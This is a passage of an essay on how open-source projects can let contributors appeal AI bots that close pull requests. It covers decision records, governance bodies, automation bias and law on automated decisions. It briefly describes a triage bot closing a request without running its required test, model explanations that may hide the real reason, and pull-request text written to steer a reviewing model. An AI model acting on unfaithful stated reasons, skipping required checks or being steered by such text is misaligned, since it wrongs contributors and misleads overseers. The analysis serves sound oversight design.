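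| Rule | "Already fixed", version 3: close only if main contains the fix and the request's new test passes on main | Both |
| Finding | Main already corrects repeating events that cross a clock change | Both |
| Evidence | Lines 210–228 of repeat.py, from pull request 398; test run: none | Both |
| System | Triage bot 2.4 assessed, closing script 1.9 acted, no person looked | Both |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, settings and full prompt | Reviewer only |
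| Score | 0.94, with a threshold of 0.90 | Reviewer only |
| Action | Closed, with a comment | Both |
| Authority | The maintainer who enabled closing under this rule on 2 September 2026 | Reviewer only |
| Time | Assessed 9 November 2026, 09:12 UTC; closed 09:20 | Both |
| Appeal | Until 9 December 2026, through the form linked in the comment | Both |

The contributor appeals on 20 November, pointing out that lines 210–228 correct daily events, while the closed request corrects weekly ones, and that the request's new test fails on the main branch.

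The reviewer retrieves commit d07b93a, adds the test from commit 8c41f2e and runs it. The test fails, so the finding was false. The record also shows that the bot never ran the test, although version 3 of the rule required it to pass. The reviewer reopens the request and tells the contributor about both errors. This takes perhaps ten minutes, and the reviewer doesn't need the score of 0.94 to do it.

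The identifiers matter because they let a reviewer find the older commit. If another developer had fixed weekly events on 15 November, the test would have passed on the code as it stood on the 20th, and a reviewer without the older commit would have concluded that the bot was right. Storing "test run: none" also lets Larkspur search its records for other closures with the same entry.

### If the model answers differently next time

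A language model can give different answers to the same question, which seems to undermine any record of its decision. If the bot closed a pull request but the reviewer's rerun would have kept it open, it isn't obvious which answer should count.

In Larkspur's case, neither should. The reviewer ran a test on the code, and the test would have failed regardless of the model's second answer. A record with enough evidence makes a rerun unnecessary, which matters because an exact rerun may soon be impossible. ClawSweeper used gpt-5.5 in May, and its current README specifies gpt-6.1-sol or, in one configuration, a private alias. A recorded alias is of little use unless the project also notes which model it pointed to that day.

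Using reruns to decide appeals would also reward persistence. Suppose a model closes a borderline request 60% of the time. A contributor who could ask for three independent reviews would have a 78% chance of getting at least one that kept the request open (1 − 0.6^3). If the model closed the request 98% of the time, the chance would be only 6%.

Repeated reviews can also work against contributors, because the reviews continue until one results in closure. Suppose a bot reviews an open issue every day, with a 1% chance of wrongly closing it each time. Over 30 days, the chance of a wrongful closure would be 26% (1 − 0.99^30) if the errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, since a model that reads an issue correctly today is likely to do so tomorrow. Still, a project should keep a record of every decision, because twenty reviews that kept an unchanged issue open are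 good evidence against the one that closed it.

### If the stated reason is not the real one

A model's explanation of its decision is also generated text, and it may not describe what led to the decision. A bot could close a pull request because the account is three days old, then write a plausible paragraph about code quality. Storing that paragraph would not show that the account's age was the reason.

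ClawSweeper's script takes the decision only from the structured field in the report, so if the prose disagrees with that field, a reviewer knows the field caused the closure. This does not explain why the model filled in the field as it did.

For many appeals, it doesn't matter what influenced the model. If the stated reason for closing a contribution is that the main branch already contains the fix, and it does not, the closure has no valid reason. What influenced the model does matter when the stated reason is vague, or when it is true but the bot ignores the same fault in other people's work.

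The simplest protection is to keep irrelevant information away from the model. If the rule is about code, the bot can leave out the author's name and account age, and the stored input will show that they were left out. The model might still infer something about the author from the writing.

If the model received the account's age, the reviewer can test whether it mattered by changing only that detail. Suppose the bot closes the request in nine of ten runs with a three-day-old account and in two of ten with a five-year-old one. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Twenty runs are too many for an appeal over a typo fix, but would be reasonable for a ban or a pattern of complaints from newcomers.

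### Evasion and privacy

Full disclosure would help some people get past the filter. OpenClaw publishes its 14-day limit for idle pull requests, so an agent could push a trivial commit every 13 days and never reach it.

For each field in the record, a project can consider whether knowing it would let someone pass without improving the work. If it would, the project can tell the contributor what kind of signal counted against them but share the exact threshold only with the reviewer. It could publish old thresholds after replacing them, so that outsiders can check how it used them.

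The model's instructions need more care, because a contributor who knows them can write pull request text meant to steer the model. According to its README, OpenClaw already treats submissions as text that an attacker may control, which is one reason the model gets no credentials to change anything. OpenClaw keeps the exact prompts of its reviews and reasonably restricts access to the owner. But it discards each attempt's copy at the next attempt, which could leave a reviewer without the instructions behind the decision under appeal.

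Most account data is public, but a stored note that an account "looks like spam" is a new accusation, and on a public page it can stay attached to someone after they have won their appeal. ClawSweeper's comment on the ClawHub request listed three developers besides the request's author as "likely related people", with a confidence rating for each. The list came from public code history and was harmless enough, but it shows how easily a review produces claims about people who took no part in it.

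A record can support a decision without storing everything behind it. When ClawSweeper scans submissions for leaked passwords, it stores the type of each finding and a disguised reference to its location, but not the password. Similarly, a record could note that an account was three days old when it triggered a rule, without copying the rest of the profile. The contributor should be able to see that entry, but it doesn't have to be public.

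### Deleted requests and how long to keep a record

Seven pull requests disappeared during the slop study, and whole projects can disappear too. Raskin and colleagues started with a list of 10,000 repositories that was only a few months old, and found that 25 were no longer available and 305 had been renamed. They warn that pull requests deleted before collection may have skewed their sample towards extreme cases.

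The project needs its own copy of the changed lines, the description and the evidence, stored apart from the pull request. Links are not enough because the linked page may be removed, and a hash can show that two copies match but cannot recreate a missing one. The closing comment should also state the main facts, because GitHub normally emails comments to the people involved, which gives the contributor a copy that the project cannot delete.

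ClawSweeper keeps the files from its review runs for 90 days, which is longer than a 30-day deadline for appeals. The reports have no stated expiry date, but according to the operating instructions, the cleanup command can delete some of them. A project should at least exempt any record with an open appeal from cleanup. Once the deadline has passed, it can remove the account data and keep the rule, the reason and the outcome, which are enough to measure how often the bot is wrong. For a ban, the project has to keep the full record until the ban ends.

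## Who decides the appeal, and what they can change

In the Larkspur example, a reviewer ran a test, saw that the bot was wrong and reopened the request. They could do this because they had permission to reopen it, could read the full record, understood the code and had no reason to defend the bot. In many projects, some people meet one or two of these conditions, but nobody meets all four.

### Power, access, competence and distance

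Reviewers need the power to reverse the decision, either directly or through someone else. A chat moderator can apologise for a bot's mistake but usually can't reopen a request the bot closed. Official bodies can also lack this power. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, has a committee that oversees projects still joining. Mentors can consult it when a project can't reach agreement, but the foundation's guidance describes the committee's role as advisory and leaves decisions to the project.

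Reviewers also need access to the record. If the project has archived the pull request, a maintainer who can merge code but doesn't administer the repository can't read it, and would have to decide the appeal without seeing it.

Whoever decides an appeal needs to understand both the code and the project's rules. A foundation's conduct committee might have every log and full authority, yet be unable to tell whether lines 210–228 of Larkspur's repeat.py handle weekly events. An excellent programmer who is new to the project could answer that in minutes, but might not know that the project exempts documentation from its testing rule.

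A reviewer has distance if they took no part in the first decision and have no stake in defending it. A maintainer who closed a request on an AI agent's advice does not have distance when hearing the appeal. If a bot closed the request by itself, a maintainer may have enough distance to judge whether the bot misread a test log, because they have not judged the case before. But a maintainer who wrote the bot's rule is badly placed to decide whether the rule is sound.

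Small projects can seldom find a reviewer who is both competent and independent. If they have to compromise, they should accept less independence. Other people can check a biased reviewer's decision if the reasons and evidence are public, but a reviewer who can't read the record, understand the code or change the outcome can't settle the appeal.

### The bodies that open source projects already have

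Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, comes closest to offering an appeal over a single contribution. Under its constitution (Debian, 2022), a Technical Committee of up to eight developers can overrule an individual developer by a 3:1 majority. In the constitution's example, a person reports a bug and proposes a solution. The committee may find the complaint justified and decide that the developer should adopt the solution, which goes well beyond reopening a request.

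The committee acts only after attempts to reach consensus have failed, and it chooses among solutions that other people have already worked out. Up to two weeks can pass between a member proposing a resolution and the start of voting, and the vote can take another week. Members may not vote when their own decision is under review, although the chair keeps a casting vote even then. The casting vote should seldom matter, because a tie falls well short of the 3:1 majority required.

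Appeals also cannot force volunteers to work, because the constitution obliges nobody to do anything for the project. An overruled developer can decline to apply the fix but must not actively work against the decision. A successful appeal gives the contributor permission for the change, but someone willing still has to apply it.

Debian's developers can override the committee by a 2:1 majority in a general resolution, a vote of the whole membership. In a project of Debian's size, one developer must propose the resolution and five others must sponsor it, so an outsider would first have to persuade six members. Sponsors can also have the disputed decision put on hold until a quick vote settles whether it applies while the full vote is pending. This is useful if the decision would do harm before the full vote, as an expulsion might.

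It is less clear who can hear an appeal against Debian's delegates, whom the project's elected leader appoints to tasks such as admitting and expelling developers. The leader can't reverse a delegate's decision, but the developers can collectively. In a mailing-list dispute at Debian (2025), one participant said it was well established that the Technical Committee can't overrule delegates either, but another had trouble finding that rule in the constitution. The project's secretary rules on such questions of interpretation, but an expelled developer could lose weeks by appealing to the wrong body first.

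Python's *PEP 13* (2018) describes a five-member Steering Council with broad authority, which the council tries to use as rarely as possible. It takes up disputes only when people have failed to settle them in other ways. A contributor could ask the council to look at a closed pull request, but should expect it to send the question back to the maintainers if none of them has reviewed the pull request yet.

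A project management committee runs each Apache project, and the Apache Software Foundation tells people to take disputes about a project's decisions to that committee and keep them there. The foundation's board hears complaints about the committee's own behaviour, governance and breaches of Apache policy. A dispute over one wrongly closed contribution therefore belongs with the committee, and would concern the board only as part of a larger problem, such as a committee that ignores its own rules.

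Under the voting rules of the Apache Software Foundation, a qualified voter can also veto a code change, and the veto stands until that voter withdraws it. A veto without a technical justification is invalid, so an appeal can dispute whether the voter gave one, but not whether it outweighs the case for the change. Rules hosted by the Apache Software Foundation (2020), apparently those of the database project Cassandra, do allow people to escalate disagreements over vetoes to the project committee, but strongly discourage it.

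A bot that closes a request hasn't cast a vote, so Apache's rule on vetoes gives the closure no special protection. But a maintainer could veto the request and copy an AI agent's criticism as the technical justification. If the criticism sounds technical enough, the veto may be harder to overturn than any decision the bot could make by itself. Committees should treat such a veto as valid only if the maintainer can defend the criticism without the agent.

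These bodies are better suited to disputes about rules, bans and lost commit rights than to ordinary closures. If eight committee members each spent an hour on an appeal, it would take eight hours of their time, 32 times the 15 minutes assumed earlier for a single reviewer. A contributor appealing the closure of a two-line fix needs only one maintainer who has permission to reopen it.

### Appeal routes in AI policies

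It is hard to find an AI contribution policy that tells contributors how to appeal against a closure. Some projects may have an appeal route that their policy doesn't mention, since Robles and German found that projects often make their most important statements about AI in blog posts and other informal places. But a contributor who has just received a closing message will probably look in the policy first.

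The Rust programming language project has some parts of an appeals process. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, announced that five of its teams had adopted rules for the main repository. Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, reviewers should not investigate suspected violations themselves or treat writing style as evidence, because people writing in a second language, neurodivergent people and those who explain at length are the most likely to be falsely accused. Unless a violation is clear, reviewers should take their suspicions to the moderation team instead of accusing anyone in public. The moderators also ask to see cases that turn out not to be violations, which should give them a better sense of how often suspicions are wrong.

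This gives an accused contributor a rule to quote and brings in people who didn't form the original suspicion. However, the reviewer starts the process, and the policy describes no equivalent step for a contributor whose request a reviewer has already closed. The policy treats lying about AI use like other conduct violations, which bring a warning first and possibly a ban if repeated. Rust's *Code of Conduct* lets anyone who thinks a ban was unjustified raise it privately with the moderator who imposed it or with another moderator, who is somewhat removed from the decision but belongs to the same team.

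LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has an escalation path that starts with the maintainers rather than the contributor. Maintainers can label a request "extractive" if it would take more from the project than it gives. The project acknowledges that nobody can weigh this objectively and leaves the judgement to the maintainers. If the contributor doesn't improve the request enough, the maintainers are supposed to escalate it to moderators, who can lock the conversation, which also stops the contributor from objecting there.

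At the Open Transit Software Foundation, which makes software for public transport, maintainers may close anything that looks or feels AI-generated and won't debate whether it was, so contributors can't appeal on the ground that it wasn't (Brethorst, 2025). This rule is at least honest, and it may be the only workable one for people with an hour a week to spare. But the foundation also bans people who repeatedly submit AI-generated work, so several closures that nobody was allowed to dispute could add up to a ban. A contributor facing such a ban should be able to contest the earlier closures.

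Other policies give maintainers similar freedom. Asterisk, a telephone system, lets them close without further review any pull requests that appear fully AI-generated. Typescript-eslint, a tool that checks code for mistakes, leaves the decision to close requests to them. The Python project may block people who repeatedly open unproductive requests.

The Ghostty terminal project "denounces" people who repeatedly break its rules or submit poor work, adding them to a public list of bad actors. Bots then close everything they post to the project, which would include an appeal, so a denounced person would have to reach a maintainer some other way.

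### If there is only one maintainer

A maintainer who works alone can review an appeal themselves after a delay. If a bot closed the request, this is the first human review, so the lack of a colleague matters less. The maintainer could set aside an hour a month for appeals and read each contributor's objection before the bot's reasons. If the maintainer also made the first decision, the delay gives them time to cool down but does not make them independent, and they should probably say so.

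A trusted outsider can provide that distance. Two people who each run a small library could agree to hear each other's appeals, which would also share the work fairly. If the repository belongs to an organisation, the outsider can be given GitHub's triage role, which lets them reopen pull requests but not change the code. The outsider may not know the project well, but they can check whether the description includes test results or whether two pull requests fix the same bug. The maintainer should still decide questions about the project's direction.

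A project that joins a foundation may still have no outside body that can decide appeals about code. Foundations that support open source often handle money and legal matters, and some have no say in the code. Debian's constitution gives the organisations that hold its assets no authority over its technical or other decisions. When Hashimoto announced that Ghostty would move under a non-profit, he told users that nothing would change technically. A foundation could still agree to hear appeals against bans, which are rare and don't always require knowledge of the code, but the project has to ask it to.

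An appeal can also succeed by default if the project misses a deadline. PhishDestroy, which keeps a public list of suspected scam websites, lets their owners contest a listing. According to PhishDestroy's *Domain owner appeal*, an AI analyses part of each appeal and a human operator makes the final decision. If no operator confirms the appeal within 48 hours, PhishDestroy automatically removes the site from its pages, its GitHub repository and its database.

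Granting an appeal automatically when nobody answers within 48 hours is risky for a list of scams, because a criminal could appeal during a holiday, when nobody might be working. It would be safer for pull requests, since the maintainer can still refuse a reopened one. A lone maintainer would need a much longer deadline, perhaps 30 days, and a limit of one pending appeal per person. Without that limit, an agent could appeal every closure and wait for all the pull requests to reopen.

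A maintainer who can't manage any of this can announce that closures are final, which is better than inviting appeals that nobody will read.

### Whether an AI system can hear the appeal

A project short of people might ask an AI model to decide appeals. Running the same model again, as ClawSweeper's re-review does, mostly catches occasional mistakes. Suppose a model has wrongly closed 100 pull requests and would repeat the mistake on 90 of them. Running it again would correct ten, while a different model that made the same mistake on 60 of the 100 would correct 40.

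A second model will repeat some of the first model's mistakes, because some requests are hard for any model to judge, such as a correct change with a confusing description. If it wrongly closes 5% of good requests overall, it will therefore rescue fewer than 95% of those the first model wrongly closed. Baltes and colleagues warn that an AI tool reviewing AI-written code may repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote it, and a model reviewing appeals could do the same. A project can measure how often the second model repeats the first's mistakes by giving it some closures that people have already overturned, without telling it the outcome.

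An appeal also gives the model the contributor's argument to read. This should help if the model missed a line of code that the contributor can now point to, but it also lets the contributor write text meant to steer the model. Models are particularly poorly suited to deciding appeals about whether a person wrote the code. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that language models are very poor at detecting other language models, and the researchers warn that people could fake signs of engagement as easily as they produce the contributions.

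Rust's policy has a rule for first decisions that would also work for appeals. An AI review can advise, but no team may treat it as enough to merge or reject a change. A reviewer who wants an AI comment to hold up a pull request has to endorse it and take responsibility for the analysis. Under this rule, an AI could run the contributor's test, find the relevant lines and draft an answer, but a person would decide the appeal.

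Letting the AI grant appeals but not refuse them would limit the harm from its mistakes but save little time. A wrongly granted appeal usually gives the project one more review to do, while a wrong refusal may lose the contributor for good. But if agents sent the 250 appeals in the earlier example and one in ten were valid, the AI could settle at most 25 of them. A person would still have to read the other 225, which would take about 56 hours instead of 62. Most of the time that could be saved is in refusals, which are the decisions that most need a person.

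A person who gets an AI's analysis may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

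Other studies have found smaller effects. *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Neither result comes from appeals about code, where a maintainer can run a test instead of relying on judgement alone. But many appeals don't depend on a test result, and a volunteer who has worked through a long queue has a strong incentive to accept a tidy summary.

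A reviewer can reduce the risk by reading the contributor's objection and the code before the AI's conclusion, and by looking at any confidence score last. The project also needs a way to check that reviewers are assessing each appeal. If nine in ten appeals are unfounded, someone who refuses every one is right 90% of the time, so a high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show that a reviewer has assessed them. The project could test this by mixing in a few old closures it knows were wrong and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

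### What a successful appeal should change

Reopening the pull request is the obvious remedy, but other parts of the system can undo it. Vouch, Hashimoto's trust system, runs its check whenever somebody opens or reopens a pull request, according to its documentation. If the project has set Vouch to close requests from people who aren't on the approved list, the bot will close a reopened request unless a maintainer corrected the author's status first.

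| Remedy | What can go wrong | What the reviewer should also do |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen the request | A bot checks the author again and closes it | Correct the author's status first |
| Restore its place in the queue | An inactivity timer counts the weeks it was closed | Restart the timer |
| Remove a label | The closure still counts as an offence | Delete it from any count towards a ban |
| Lift a ban | Other projects have copied the ban | Tell them about the correction |

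Restoring a place in the queue can be awkward even when the timers work correctly. If the project has already reviewed requests sent at the same time, the reopened one should come next. But another contributor may have already fixed the same bug, and it would be unfair to discard their work. The reviewer can then only correct the record and perhaps credit both people. If the rest of the code has changed, the contributor should get time to update the request before any deadline restarts.

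Trust lists that projects share are the hardest thing to correct. A project using Vouch records the people it vouches for and those it has denounced, with or without a reason, in a plain text file. Other projects can set their own copies of Vouch to read that file, so a person denounced by one project can lose access to several others that have never seen their work.

Removing a denouncement doesn't always restore access. Vouch treats a person as vouched, denounced or unknown, and someone removed from the list becomes unknown. A project that blocks only denounced people will let them in, but one that requires a vouch will still close their requests. To restore a contributor's earlier status, the reviewer may have to vouch for them. This can matter even for long-time contributors. Ghostty, for example, didn't automatically vouch for its earlier contributors when it adopted the system.

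The correction also has to reach the other projects. Those that reread the original file will pick it up, but projects that copied the name into their own lists won't, and Vouch's documentation describes no way to notify them. The old entry may also remain in the file's history, where anyone can find it.

Projects that use someone else's list should therefore hear appeals themselves. The project that made the list may refuse to reconsider, or may have acted on a rule the second project doesn't share, such as a ban on AI. It would be safer to treat another project's denouncement as a reason to look more closely at a request, and to ignore entries with no stated reason. The practitioners Afroz and colleagues surveyed were cautious about trust systems in general. Only 39% said they were likely to base trust on verified identity or an endorsement, one of the lowest figures for any measure in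 the survey. The study leaves open how projects could share trust without closing themselves off to newcomers.

An appeal that reveals a bad rule should also lead the project to change it. A reviewer who hears individual appeals usually shouldn't be able to rewrite a rule alone, but should be able to pause it until the maintainers have discussed it, for example by making the bot label requests instead of closing them. Rust's policy is stricter about permanent changes. A major one needs two approvals and no outstanding concerns from every team that adopted the policy, though Rust's leadership council can end the policy if it sees evidence of active harm.

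None of these remedies includes a merge. Debian's committee can go further because it decides technical questions as well as complaints.

### Checking the closures that nobody appealed

A project could judge its bot by counting how many closures people get reversed, but that number depends on more than the bot's accuracy. If *e* is the share of closures that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly refused contributors who appeal, and *g* the share of their appeals that the reviewer grants, then:

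*share of closures reversed = e × a × g*

Suppose a bot closes 1,000 pull requests and 50 of those closures are wrong. If ten of the 50 contributors appeal and the reviewer grants eight of the appeals, the reversal rate is 0.8%, although the true error rate is 5%. If the project then adds a clear appeal link and 20 of the 50 appeal, the reviewer might grant 16. The reversal rate would double to 1.6%, making the bot look worse even though it hadn't changed. A project could also make its bot look better by hiding the link or refusing more appeals.

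A random sample of the closures that nobody appealed avoids this problem, because each is equally likely to be chosen whether or not its author would complain. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 contributors appealed, ten of them with a valid case, and the reviewer granted eight. The project then checks 200 of the other 970 closures and finds eight mistakes, or 4%. That rate suggests about 39 wrong closures among the 970, which brings the estimate to 47 with the eight reversals, close to the true figure of 50. The estimate omits the two valid appeals that the reviewer refused, which only a second reviewer would find.

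If a sample of 200 unappealed closures contains eight mistakes, the true error rate among such closures could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. At 15 minutes each, 200 checks would take 50 hours, so most projects would have to spread them over many months. They would also have to start again after any major change to the bot.

Automation bias can also distort the review of a sample. A checker who knows that the bot closed every request in it may start by assuming that the closures were justified. The project can mix in some requests that the bot left open and hide the bot's decisions until the checker has made their own. If the checker finds a wrongful closure, the project should reopen the request and tell its author, who may have given up months ago.

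## Appeal rights in law on automated decisions

Open source projects can choose whether to hear appeals, but banks, employers and public bodies often have less choice because several legal systems give people a right to object when software makes decisions about them. These laws seldom cover the closing of an ordinary pull request. However, courts applying them have had to settle questions that projects also face, such as what counts as a real human check and how much people need to know before they can object.

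### The right to contest in Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

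The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 spells out these rights only for contracts and consent, but the court held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too.

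### Scores that somebody else acts on

In that case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed. It held that producing the score was itself a decision because the lender relied on it so strongly. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision that was officially the bank's. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

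### What the organisation has to explain

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit as too poor. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, states that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. One suitable way to do this is to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

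Giving people the algorithm does not adequately explain a decision, because most could not understand it. A contributor can read an open source bot's code and still not know which detail of their account triggered which rule, though the project might assume that public code is explanation enough. "We would have kept this open if your account were more than 30 days old" is a better explanation than a link to 2,000 lines of code.

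If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A project does something similar when it shows some fields of a decision record only to the appeal reviewer, except that the project itself chooses what to hide.

### The human reviewers at Uber

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, an organisation may try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Two Amsterdam courts considered how much that person has to do. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and employees on a risk team then investigated. Two of them had to agree to a deactivation. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making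 Uber*, the lower court accepted this in 2021 as meaningful human intervention.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted the three drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so it was plausible that a person had really intervened. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which Uber blocked a driver temporarily and talked to them before deciding. Fountain Court (2023), an account by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act".

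The court accepted one conversation as evidence that human review was more than symbolic, but was not convinced by two reviewers and a written protocol. The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so it doesn't mean that every review without a conversation is symbolic. Records of employees overruling the software would probably have helped Uber.

The same court also narrowed the right to an explanation. Drivers could demand the factors behind a decision and their relative weight only if the decision was solely automated, according to Metikoš's Dutch commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. On the Dutch reading, a maintainer who honestly considers an agent's advice before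 refusing a change would not have to explain the advice, even if it was the main reason for the refusal.

Decisions other than dismissals also met the legal test. In *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring their probability of fraud. A court had found in 2021 that deductions from one driver's earnings by Ola, another ride-hailing company, were entirely automated, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. Assigning rides resembles ranking a queue of pull requests because nobody is refused outright. But a driver who gets fewer rides loses income, while most contributors whose requests are ranked low lose only time.

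Winning such a case doesn't always restore what the person lost. The 2023 judgments mainly required the companies to hand over information, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber was later penalised €584,000 for failing to comply. In a separate case in April 2021, an Amsterdam court did order Uber to reinstate dismissed drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended that claim, however, so the order is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

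### Newer rules in the EU, Britain and California

When Metikoš wrote, the draft of the EU's AI Act gave the people affected by AI no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act gives them one when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many systems used for credit, public benefits and work. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions that a person formally takes, so it closes part of the gap that worried Metikoš, but it doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision reviewed or reversed.

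Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026) reported in February that the duties on many high-risk systems would start on that date unless EU lawmakers quickly agreed to a delay. The current timetable is therefore worth checking before relying on the article. The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

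In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, lets organisations take most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data, such as information about health. Organisations that do this must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention and enable them to contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can add safeguards by regulation but cannot use that power to amend these four requirements.

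The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these rules in March. Its consultation (ICO, 2026) closed on 29 May, and Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that the regulator must also prepare a statutory code of practice. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers described their recruitment tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. Maintainers who approve an agent's refusals without reading them could make the same mistake.

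US states have relied more on letting people opt out. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that twelve states had laws on certain automated decisions by March 2024, but none let consumers challenge a decision's accuracy. California has since adopted regulations that come closer to a right of appeal. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, but it can instead offer an appeal to a qualified person with the authority to overturn the result. The rules apply to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue, so they would not cover a group of volunteers.

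### Idaho's Medicaid formula

A right to a hearing is of little use if nobody at the hearing can examine the decision. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell sharply, the people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

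Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, who represented the plaintiffs, later said in an interview that the lawsuit had uncovered problems with the records used to build the formula. The state had thrown out about two thirds of its past records because of errors and implausible entries, and built the formula from the rest. Individual appeals had not exposed this. Hearing officers tended to say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's result.

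People who appealed alone lost because of the missing records and the secrecy, but these same problems counted against the state once a federal court could examine the whole system. In 2016 the court held that the formula's results were so arbitrary that it violated the constitutional right to due process. Few people who lose part of a care budget can bring a class action, and hardly anybody would bring one over a pull request. Contributors have no court to turn to if a project's reviewers can't question the bot's rule.

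### What the 2024 workshop's organisers recommended

In January 2024, Landau and three colleagues brought together officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates to discuss how people could challenge automated decisions by government. The organisers then drew on the discussion to write 17 recommendations. They intended these to build on a presidential order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

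Several recommendations deal with the problems that appeared in Idaho. Landau and colleagues want governments to notify the public before adopting a system, and to tell each person that software played a part in their case and what they would have to show to contest the decision. Contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. Officials who hear appeals should receive special training in the risks of automated systems. Agencies should also test the means of challenge on real cases before introducing a system, and be prepared to abandon the system if people can't contest its decisions well enough.

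Another recommendation is that appellants should be able to use criteria that the software leaves out. If the law provides for "medically necessary" treatment, for example, an appellant must be able to prove necessity with factors that are not in the program. Similarly, if a project requires proof of testing but its bot accepts only a screenshot, a contributor should be able to appeal with a log instead.

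The organisers apply their recommendations to software that merely advises. In their example, a system assigns someone a credit score of 580, and a loan officer may approve only scores above 580. Although the officer formally refuses the loan, the algorithm has made the decision.

The organisers' demand for reproducibility is harder to meet. They want the same inputs to produce the same outputs when somebody challenges a decision, which requires a record of every version of the system. A project can do this for a script, but often not for a language model that a company hosts and may withdraw. The recommendations on procurement, federal oversight and a central training function make little sense for volunteers. The organisers also call for research into "out-of-control" contestability, in which AI bots flood an agency with comments, and maintainers have good reason to share that concern.

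### Whether a closed pull request counts

Article 22 could apply to a project's bot only if the GDPR covers the project. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, but a public project that keeps lists of strangers' accounts would probably not qualify. The project must also have a link to the EU, such as being run by people based there. Finally, somebody has to be responsible for how the bot uses personal data, which is easy to establish for a company such as Vercel but harder for a loose group of volunteers.

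The decision also has to concern a person. The GDPR's introductory text describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" such as someone's reliability or behaviour. A filter that weighs an account's age and recent activity evaluates the contributor, while a bot that closes a pull request because the build fails evaluates code. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft makes a related distinction between applying a fixed rule and judging a person. LangChain's check for an approved issue is a fixed rule, whereas an AI agent that guesses whether a contributor is a spammer judges a person.

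Significance is the hardest condition to meet. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, list effects such as a serious change in someone's circumstances, a lasting impact, or exclusion and discrimination. The rulings so far concern loans, phone contracts and paid driving, so applying them to open source involves some guesswork.

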